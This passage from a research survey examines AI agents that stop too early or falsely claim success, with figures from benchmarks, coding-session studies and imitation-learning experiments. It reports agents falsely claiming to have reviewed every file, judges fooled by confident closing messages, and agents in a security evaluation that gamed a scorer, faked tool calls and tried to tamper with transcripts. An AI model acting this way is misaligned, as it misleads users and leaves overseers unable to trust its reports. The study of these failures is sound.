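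In the two remaining designs, 1,042 attempts ended without a status. If all of these failed, as seems likely, false successes make up about 49% of failures rather than 75.8%. Agents in these designs reported "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false.

Stopping after too little work might account for many false claims of success on easy tasks, but on hard tasks false claims tend to follow long attempts. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success, compared with 37 before admitting failure. On the hardest tasks, they averaged 51 calls before a false claim and 34 before an admission. Many false claims also came after the agent had mostly read information from the apps without changing anything.

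### Model judges and confident closings

A developer who can't check the environment directly might ask another language model to read the attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, each with several prompts, on the customer service conversations. The judges' answers give every attempt a score for how likely it is to have failed.

Advani measures the judges by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't improve on this.

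The judges seem to have relied partly on confident language in the agent's last message. Three of them gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when that message claimed completion than when it admitted failure. Because other features of the conversations could explain this difference, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite only the last message of 50 honest failures so that it claimed success. Two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 cases that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure. The actions and their results were unchanged, so the new wording must have caused the different verdicts.

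But closing language can't be the whole explanation. When Advani deleted the last message, the AUROC rose by only 0.004 to 0.076 for four of the five judges, and the judges still missed most of the evidence in the rest of the conversation.

The AppWorld results are harder to interpret. The judges saw only a list of calls to the apps, and Advani reports that they treated long and complicated lists as a sign of success. Their best AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures was 0.54, but this doesn't show that they failed to detect false success. The judges had to say whether the task was complete, and the right answer is "no" in both cases, so even a perfect judge could score around 0.5.

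Advani also trained simple classifiers on word patterns, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer service tasks they hadn't seen. Advani reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of attempts catches 72% of false successes with one of these classifiers and only 13% with the best judge. These two numbers aren't comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the attempts in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of attempts could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes in its test. The classifier also has a higher AUROC than the judge, which is a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

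Judges of this kind may also select training data for filtered behaviour cloning. If most of the failed attempts they accept end in a confident message, the student can learn to write that message and stop, whether or not the work is done. Advani's results suggest that developers should expect errors of this kind, although the study didn't train any agents on the judges' selections.

### CodeActionBench

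In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking three bowls. The agent receives camera images and readings from the robot, and controls it through individual commands or short Python programs. To stop, the agent submits a written report and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the result, but the agent never sees the verdict. Each task also limits the number of commands and the simulated time.

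The benchmark builds on an earlier collection of tasks that records a success as soon as the goal condition holds, much like oracle stopping. Lyu and colleagues changed this rule for 21 of the 25 tasks, so that an attempt succeeds only if the condition still holds at the end. For example, an agent fails if it stacks the bowls correctly and then knocks them over.

The evaluation covered nine configurations, each a model together with the program that runs it. Seven used the same reference program. The other two were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool. Claude Opus 5 was also tested with the reference program. Each configuration made 75 attempts, three per task.

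| | Failed attempts | False success claims | Share of failures | Attempts with any claim | Share of these that falsely claim success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 20 | 3 | 15% | 72 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reference) | 38 | 13 | 34% | 63 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 41 | 11 | 27% | 54 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60 | 19 | 32% | 37 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 9 | 14% | 21 | 43% |
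| Qwen 3.8 Max | 64 | 6 | 9% | 29 | 21% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66 | 5 | 8% | 20 | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 7 | 11% | 20 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73 | 1 | 1% | 5 | 20% |

"Any claim" includes admissions of failure. Claude Sonnet 5 hit a limit in 69 of its 75 attempts, so it rarely got to make a claim, which helps it look the most honest when judged by the share of failures. Claude Opus 5 looks the least honest by that measure. Across all nine configurations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended with no claim, mostly because the agent had reached a limit.

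The rate of false success claims is more informative when it covers only failures in which the agent said whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of 17 such cases, or 18%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 27 with the reference program and 11 of 23 with Claude Code, or 48% in both. The two Opus configurations differ when all failures are counted, at 34% and 27%, because the agent ran out of time or commands at different rates. The other six models together falsely claimed success in 47 of 79 cases, or 59%.

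These false claims are closer to premature termination than those in the customer service data, because the agent ended the attempt itself before reaching a limit. It usually could have looked at the scene again or tried another movement. Some of the claims may follow near misses, though. The instructions state the goal without the thresholds, such as how close an object must be to its target, so an agent can place it almost correctly and sincerely report success. The numbers for GPT-6 Astra are also too small to support a precise rate, and every attempt at a task started from the same arrangement of objects.

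### A forged confirmation

The robot has to judge success from images, which is difficult. A web agent often receives an explicit confirmation, but this can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests web agents while interfering with what happens on the site. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to return an item. It submitted the return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the status of the order.

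In this case, the stop cue was present but the success criterion was not met. However, the agent had seen nothing to contradict the confirmation, and a person might have trusted it too, so the case doesn't show that the agent relied on a shortcut.

Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended at least 99% of the altered tasks by declaring completion, and between 54% and 85% of those attempts had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of attempts, but they were hardly more reliable when they did, as 55% and 58% of those attempts had failed.

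### Differences in training that the benchmarks don't isolate

Most of the models in these benchmarks learned from a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, or from methods their developers haven't disclosed. A high rate of false claims therefore can't be traced to imitation. The models also differ in size, training data and general ability, so comparing models from different developers doesn't isolate the effect of imitation either.

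VIGIL includes one closer comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The standard version reached the goal more often than the one that reasons at length before acting (39.2% versus 30.7%) but scored lower on $B$ (18.9% versus 26.4%). Chen and colleagues report this as an observation and don't identify the cause. In AppWorld, the design of the program around the model also mattered, because it determined whether a failed attempt could end in an admission of failure.

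Bai and colleagues used a set-up that could better isolate the effect of imitation. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 300 demonstrations for each of twelve ways of controlling a robot. About a third of the demonstrations came from successful attempts by a stronger model and the rest from scripts. When the model issued one action at a time, this training raised its average success rate from 2.0% to 29.6%. Comparing the model's false claims of completion before and after training would measure the effect of these demonstrations. About half of the scripted demonstrations include a deliberate error and a recovery. Training without them would test whether seeing an expert carry on after an error makes an agent less likely to stop too early.

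## Records of agents in use: unfinished work, completion claims and rival explanations

Commercial coding agents also stop before finishing their work, and their final reports often hide this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures such reports with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. A report is an overclaim if its description of the work contradicts the agent's tool records, for example by saying the agent read a file it never opened.

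### Reviewing files that fit in the context window

Three of the tasks use code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two use text. In one, the agent vets 240 files of mathematical proofs, and in the other it turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a work plan.

The researchers ran eight commercial models in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which leaves 1,140 runs. Each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is large enough to hold the files for any one task. The proofs fill 76% of the smallest window, and each of the other tasks fills at most 27%.

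The benchmark uses a lenient rule, under which a file counts as read once a tool has returned to the agent one line that occurs in no other file, even if the line came from a search. Lines read by subagents, the helpers that an agent can start, also count, but a filename in a directory listing does not. Of the runs that passed this test for every file, 17.8% had covered less than half of the lines. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol saw 57% of the lines and reported that it had read all 240 files, which counts as true under this rule.

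Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of these runs, another language model compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. A report counted as misleading if it falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports.

| | Runs | Every file read | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
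|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

An explicit false claim is more serious than an omission. Grok 4.6 rarely made such claims, but it usually didn't mention the files it had left unread. The prompt asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so this omission made its answer poor but not false. An unread file also doesn't always mean that the agent stopped too early. Someone planning a team's work could reasonably filter the backlog and read only the likely candidates, and the researchers accept that targeted searching can be legitimate.

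In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 files and reported reading all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 87, told the user it had read 74 line by line, and said the main gap was the 113 proofs it had not read. Both agents stopped with most of the proofs unread, but only Sonnet 5 made a false claim.

To see whether unread files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that read every file. The false claim itself probably didn't cause the misses, since agents that told users their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%).

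These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work instead of invented tasks. The sessions came from 1,639 code repositories and dated from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers looked for breakdowns that the developer visibly corrected or complained about. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates and, in a second pass, kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

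In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the state of its work, typically by claiming success too early. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions or tasks. It leaves out cases where the developer fixed the code without complaining or never noticed that the claim was false.

In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database had no column for it. The agent could probably have found this error by trying to add one itself, so the case looks like premature termination as well as a false success claim. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the false claim from the log, as was true for almost half of the misreporting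 episodes.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. But complaints per user message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more common. Part of the rise may also come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. The upward trend was not statistically significant within either group.

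### A research agent that stopped after four turns

An agent can also stop far too early without claiming success. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested eight combinations of model and agent program on 100 research tasks drawn mostly from recent papers. The agent had to work through six stages without human help, from forming a hypothesis to running experiments and reviewing its own report. Attempts averaged 92.3 steps.

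One attempt by Qwen3.7-Max, running in Claude Code, ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis, an alternative it rejected, and a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong. It then said that it was stopping, had completed the first stage, and was ready for the next instruction. It had written no experiment code and saved no result, so it scored zero. Its message was accurate, so this was a premature termination without a false success claim.

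Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, but the case they describe includes no difficulty. A second attempt by the same model suggests another explanation, since in both attempts the agent acted as if it were in a chat with someone who would reply. In the second, it started some forecasting models in the background, promised to check the results later, and asked the user what to focus on next. No user was present, and the program killed the unfinished job when the agent's turn ended.

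Stops like these, together with two other kinds of failure to change plans, account for only about 3% of the 12,712 failures in the study. Far more often, in 82.5% of attempts, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and handed in the report anyway. In one attempt to forecast a building's heating and cooling load, the agent discovered that its comparison model was broken. It could have fixed the model by changing one line, but it didn't, and it opened its abstract with the claim that depended on the broken model.

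These attempts also count as premature termination if the agent still had time to fix the flaw. The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks because an AI judge assigned the labels. Fei and colleagues also have less confidence in this group of failures because human experts find them harder to agree on.

### What developers report about their own agents

Developers have found false completion claims in their own models, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors in coding traffic. Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards for the Claude 5 models. It also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them.

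OpenAI's older model o3 made false claims about its own actions. The company's 2025 GPT-5 system card attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay. In his account, frontier agents oversell incomplete work because they pursue apparent success ahead of real success or honesty.

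Training with such graders is one possible explanation for the unfinished reviews and false reports. The agents might also have learned to stop early by copying demonstrations, run short of context, or tried to save effort. They might have been following their instructions or the conventions of the program running them, or they might have lacked the ability to do better. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run.

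### Context and cost

A full context window can't explain most of the OverclaimBench results. The security audit takes up 17,381 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest commercial window. In one audit, Claude Fable 5 still opened only 41 of the 100 files and missed all four planted defects. It reported reading the full source, "roughly 2,300 lines across ~100 files", which is the size of the whole folder. The researchers do not rule out some effect of context limits on the open-weight models.

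Pressure to keep runs short is harder to rule out. Every run ended on its own rather than at an outside limit, but training with short interaction limits or a penalty on long attempts could have taught an agent to read sparingly.

An experimenter could keep the number of files fixed and vary only their length. If agents are saving effort, they should leave more files unread as the files get longer, even when all of them fit easily in the context window, and a prompt that offers a generous budget should reduce the number left unread. If the context window is the problem, errors should appear mainly when the text approaches the window's limit, and offering a larger budget should make little difference.

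### Instructions and the program around the agent

There is better evidence that instructions affect how much agents read. OverclaimBench repeated the tasks with six of the models, telling them either to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or to do everything themselves. Agents told to do everything themselves left files unread in 342 of 600 runs, compared with 195 of 600 for those told to use subagents.

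The share of those incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete. The share may also have risen partly because of which reviews remained incomplete.

The prompt's wording may affect how often models leave files unread, even when they don't use subagents. In the main experiment, where the prompt didn't mention subagents, Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models never used them and left files unread in 280 of 400 runs. When the prompt told these models not to use subagents and to do all the work themselves, they left files unread in 211 of 400. The two sets of runs come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

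The agent program can add instructions that the user never sees. A user's bug report on Claude Code describes a built-in instruction that tells Opus 5, but not other models, to avoid subagents unless the user asks for them. This could explain why Opus 5 never used subagents in the main experiment, while Sonnet 5, running in the same program, used them in 61 of 100 runs.

The program also determines what counts as a stop, and in many coding agents any message without a tool request counts. Pausing for approval after forming a hypothesis is sensible when a person is present, but it ends the attempt in an unattended run. This explanation fits the two Qwen attempts better than any other.

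OverclaimBench includes a few similar cases. Eight of the 200 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B ended without a review, some with a message that the work was still under way. When the researchers repeated each of these eight runs once in the same set-up, all of them produced a review.

To test whether the program is treating a pause as the end of the task, it could reply "continue" whenever the agent ends its turn without having saved the required file. If the agent then completes the task, the first stop was only a pause. If it stops again at once or says the work is done, the stop had another cause. A comparison group should receive the same reply after finished work, because an agent that always obeys "continue" will also carry on when it should stop.

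### Ability

Some agents say their work is finished because they can't tell that it isn't. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. They therefore failed to report defects mainly because they had read too little, but they also left out some after seeing all the relevant lines.

To study such misses, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that it may have recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. A model that makes this mistake would miss the defect even if it read every file.

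Judging completion was already a weak point in 2024, when Pan and colleagues gave their web agents a judge, a language model that commented on the agent's progress and decided when the task was complete. Without the judge, an attempt could take up to 1.5 times as many steps as a human recording of the task. GPT-4 completed 16.9% of 130 tasks on live websites without a judge, 13.8% when GPT-4 was also the judge, and 8.5% when the judge was a version of GPT-4 that could see images. Pan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overconfident judgements of completion and to poor feedback building up in the agent's memory.

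They then gave the GPT-4 judge a description of the completion criteria, based on human recordings. The agent reached 52.3% of the required milestones, up from 46.9% without a judge, but it completed only 16 tasks (12.3%), compared with 22 without a judge. That difference is small, but describing the criteria to the judge did not lead the agent to complete more tasks.

Lack of ability doesn't fully explain unfinished work or misleading completion claims. The research agents in Fei and colleagues' study often wrote down the flaws they then left in place. In its subagent experiment, OverclaimBench also found no sign that more capable models within either the Claude or the GPT family were less likely to mislead about an incomplete review.

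An experimenter could test whether an agent has lost track of its work by interrupting it just before its final report and asking which files it hasn't read. If it can't answer correctly, it has lost track. If it answers correctly but would otherwise have claimed a full review, the problem is in how it reports. The experimenter could then block the stop action and see whether the agent reads the remaining files and finds their defects.

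### Graders or copied habits

Suppose an agent has read 80 of 100 files during reinforcement learning, and the grader sees only its final report. Claiming to have read all 100 may earn full reward, while admitting that it skipped 20 earns less. Training would then favor the false claim. OpenAI's account of o3 directly supports this explanation, but only for that model. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports more cheating on its hardest agent tasks. This also fits the explanation, since a false claim saves the most work on those tasks.

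OpenAI says it responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the reviews, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete. A model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped halfway.

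*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also considers the case where the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always does the work it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. The agent may learn only to make the claim, which becomes false once a task is long or tedious. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization.

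Behaviour cloning can have the same result, because a student may copy an expert's closing sentence, such as "I reviewed all the files", after an incomplete review. The OverclaimBench results fit both accounts equally well. The researchers did not vary how any model was trained, and they say that testing whether pressure from graders causes overclaiming is beyond their study's scope. The coding sessions and the research tasks don't separate the two accounts either.

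A developer with access to earlier versions of a model could start testing these explanations by running the same file reviews on the model after its imitation stage and again after reinforcement learning. If the earlier version makes false claims just as often, reinforcement learning isn't needed to produce them. If the rate rises only after reinforcement learning, the developer could train two copies of the earlier version on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also checks which files the agent opened. If false claims increased only in the first copy, that would suggest that grading only the report caused the increase.

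The developer could test for copied habits by changing the demonstrations. Two students could train on the same full reviews, except that one set would leave out the closing sentence about having read every file. If only the student that saw this sentence uses it after incomplete reviews, it has copied the sentence without the condition that made it true. Both students might still leave the same number of files unread, so the experiment would have to record unread files and false claims separately.

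The checking grader would also need tool records that the agent can't alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the evaluation's scorer. METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with those transcripts.

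## Comparison with driving and control: policies that rely on the wrong signal

Research on driving, simulated robots and video games offers cleaner evidence about imitation than tests of commercial agents do, because the researchers trained their own policies to imitate an expert and could change one input at a time. Some of these policies learned to follow a signal that merely accompanied the expert's actions. Most of the policies have no stop action, so the experiments are better evidence of how a policy comes to rely on the wrong signal than of how it ends a task.

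### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined car. One cloned driver is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the car brakes. Another is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings of the expert well, but the one with the extra information from the dashboard drives worse, because it learns to brake only when the light is on. They call this causal misidentification, and later papers call it causal confusion.

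Suppose a recording covers 200 moments and the expert brakes once, from moment 91 to moment 110. The brake light lags by one moment, so it is on from 92 to 111. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only at moments 91 and 111, which makes it 99% accurate. But a car that follows the rule on the road never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

The light predicts braking because both depend on the expert's previous action. That action switched the light on, and since braking lasts for a while, it also makes braking likely now. In the recording, the expert brakes at 19 of the 20 moments when the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the expert would brake at only 10% of them, as at any other time:

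$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on})) = 0.10.$$

A clone trained on the recording learns the left-hand probability. When the clone drives, its own actions control the light, so the correlation no longer helps.

De Haan and colleagues produced this failure in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong and the one-legged robot Hopper. For each task, they trained two clones on the same demonstrations. One clone also saw the previous action, which was drawn on the screen as a symbol in the Atari games. Both clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those that did either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted held-out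 expert moves better than the other clone but scored lower when it played.

The same pattern appears in driving results by Wang and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. A clone given the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than one without them (0.834 against 0.989). On the road, it drove about half as far and needed 2.94 interventions on average, against 1.30. It also had more collisions, though the number varied a lot. A car's past positions are a natural input for a driver, so this misleading signal was not added artificially.

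To repair such a clone, de Haan and colleagues split the observations into $n$ factors, such as the pedestrian and the brake light. The expert might respond to any subset of these factors, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. The researchers train a single network to cover them all by hiding random factors during training and indicating to the network which ones are visible. They then collect new evidence to choose among the subsets. They can run the policy with different factors hidden and keep the subset that earns the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions.

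In the car example, a driver that sees only the light never brakes and soon has an accident, while a driver that sees only the pedestrian does well. A few trips would show which is which, but it would be hard to tell from the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues ran policies with different factors hidden and found the true causes within tens of attempts in MountainCar, a simple driving task, and in Hopper. Querying an expert also helped in both tasks but was ineffective in the Atari games. The method also depends on having separate factors. When they mixed the factors in MountainCar, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

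### Copying the previous action

A clone can often infer the previous action from its recent observations, even if that action isn't displayed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only at the moment when the expert switches from the brake to the throttle. When it drives the car itself, the policy repeats its own braking and never drives off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and they expect it when the expert's consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals what those actions were.

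The test used six simulated robots. Each clone received the positions of the robot's joints at the two most recent moments, but not their speed. A separate network then predicted the robot's next action from its last nine actions alone. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone's actions and 0.0086 for the expert's.

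The clones whose predictability had increased most also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward, which suggests that they were not just smoothing out random variation in the expert's movements. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

To make it harder for the clone to copy the previous action, Wen and colleagues train it against an adversary. The clone turns its observations into internal features, and the adversary tries to recover the previous action from those features and the current action. Training rewards the clone for features that make the adversary fail. Because the adversary already has the current action, the clone can keep the information that the two actions share, which it needs to choose well. The results on Hopper show that imitation error can be a poor guide to performance.

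| | Error in predicting the expert's next action | Reward on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 0.0009 | 293 |
| Clone trained against the adversary | 0.0095 | 683 |
| Expert | – | 1,780 |

The clone trained against the adversary predicted the expert's actions about ten times worse, yet earned more than twice the reward. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086. DAgger achieved a similar 1,120 with 1,000 expert labels.

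Histories can still be useful even when they lead to copying. In five of the six tasks, the ordinary clone did better with two observations than with one, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show which way the robot is moving. Removing the history to prevent copying may therefore hurt performance more than the copying does.

### Cars that do not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their imitation-trained policy received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the demonstrations, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped at the next moment, for example at a red light. The policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia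 problem.

If an expert waits at each light for 100 time steps and drives off at the last one, 99 of its 100 decisions at standstill are to stay. A clone that uses only its speed and takes the most likely action will therefore stay every time it is stopped. Staying keeps its speed at zero, so the same cue is present at the next step, even if the light has turned green.

Codevilla and colleagues counted the attempts in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of attempts that failed this way rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the clone trained on 10 hours did best overall. All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so more hours added little variety. The extra hours did not make the traffic light more useful for predicting the driver's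 actions, and may have strengthened the clone's reliance on the car's speed.

To fix this, they trained the same network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This makes the network learn visible signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and rely less on the speed input. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

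Codevilla and colleagues also compared two clones that differed only in their training seed. One had more collisions with other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and timed out more often. A difference in stopping between two agents that were each trained once could therefore be partly due to chance.

Hiding the speedometer doesn't solve the problem if the clone also sees past images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) withheld the speed but gave a clone the current image and six earlier ones. In many of its failures, the car again stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. The clone could also copy its earlier motion when it should have stopped. In one attempt, it drove through an intersection and then failed to stop behind another vehicle.

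Chuang and colleagues tested directly whether the clone relied on apparent motion. They took moments when the car was moving and the clone chose to keep driving, then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. The scene ahead stayed the same, but the car now appeared to have been standing still. In 40.88% of cases, the clone switched to stopping. The stop cues of language agents still need a similar test, one that changes a possible cue and leaves the reason for stopping unchanged.

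Their remedy separates the history from the current image. One part of the network receives the history and learns to predict only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, so training does little to encourage it to store the previous action itself. The part that drives receives the current image and a summary from the first part. With this design, the clone switched to stopping in 16.18% of the altered cases.

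It also completed more routes. The table gives the average number of successes in 100 attempts in dense traffic, in the town and weather used for training.

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Current and past images | 34.1 |
| Current and past images, with the adversary of Wen and colleagues | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on moments when the expert's action changes | 41.9 |
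| DAgger with 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 |

The adversary that had helped the simulated robots did not help here. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the much larger input, since each observation is an image instead of a few joint positions. Giving extra weight to the rare moments when the expert's action changes, where copying the previous action gives the wrong answer, worked better.

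### Learned rewards that favour ending early or late

Some imitation algorithms end attempts at the wrong time for a reason that has nothing to do with misleading observations. In adversarial imitation, the policy acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert, the policy receives a reward that increases with $D$. Two common choices are

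$$r = -\log(1-D), \qquad r = \log D.$$

Both rewards encourage the policy to resemble the expert, but the left-hand one is never negative and the right-hand one is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this matters when an attempt can end early, because many implementations give zero reward for all the time after the end. The policy therefore loses reward by ending early if every step earns a positive reward, and avoids further negative rewards by ending early if every step earns a negative one.

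*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test of this with three states. From state 0, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the attempt. If the agent never moves to state 2, the attempt ends after ten steps. In the version called EarlyTerm+, every step gives a reward of 1, so the best policy keeps moving between states 0 and 1. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy ends the attempt as soon as it can.

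The imitating agent never sees these true rewards. It learns its own reward from an optimal expert's demonstrations. Suppose this learned reward has a magnitude of 0.5 and the same sign at every step.

| Reward per step | Total if the attempt ends after two steps | Total after ten steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (true reward, EarlyTerm+) | 2 | 10 | Continue |
| −1 (true reward, EarlyTerm−) | −2 | −10 | End |
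| +0.5 (learned) | 1 | 5 | Continue |
| −0.5 (learned) | −1 | −5 | End |

In EarlyTerm+, an agent whose learned reward is always negative ends the attempt after two steps, even if every demonstration continues for ten steps. An agent whose learned reward is always positive keeps going in EarlyTerm−, although the expert ended the attempt at the first opportunity.

Freire and colleagues found both biases among three implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A developer who tested only one version of the task could therefore mistake a bias for skill.

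Kostrikov and colleagues also show how a positive reward can make an agent repeat itself. In their example, the expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal. Another policy returns once from the second state to the first before it reaches the goal. The discriminator outputs zero for the backward step because the expert never took it, so that step earns no reward, but the repeated forward step earns a second one. With rewards of $-\log(1-D)$, a fully trained discriminator and a discount of 0.99 per step, the detour earns about 2.44 in total and the expert's route about 1.78.

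The opposite bias can appear even if the reward formula can give both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy steps and gives them mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents then commonly learn to finish early to avoid further penalties.

They solve this by treating the time after an attempt ends as a separate state and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. In the three-state task, an agent that receives −0.5 per step could no longer escape the penalty by ending the attempt if that state also gave −0.5 per step. Continuing and ending would then both total −5 over ten steps, and the decision would depend on whether the discriminator had learned that the expert ends the attempt there.

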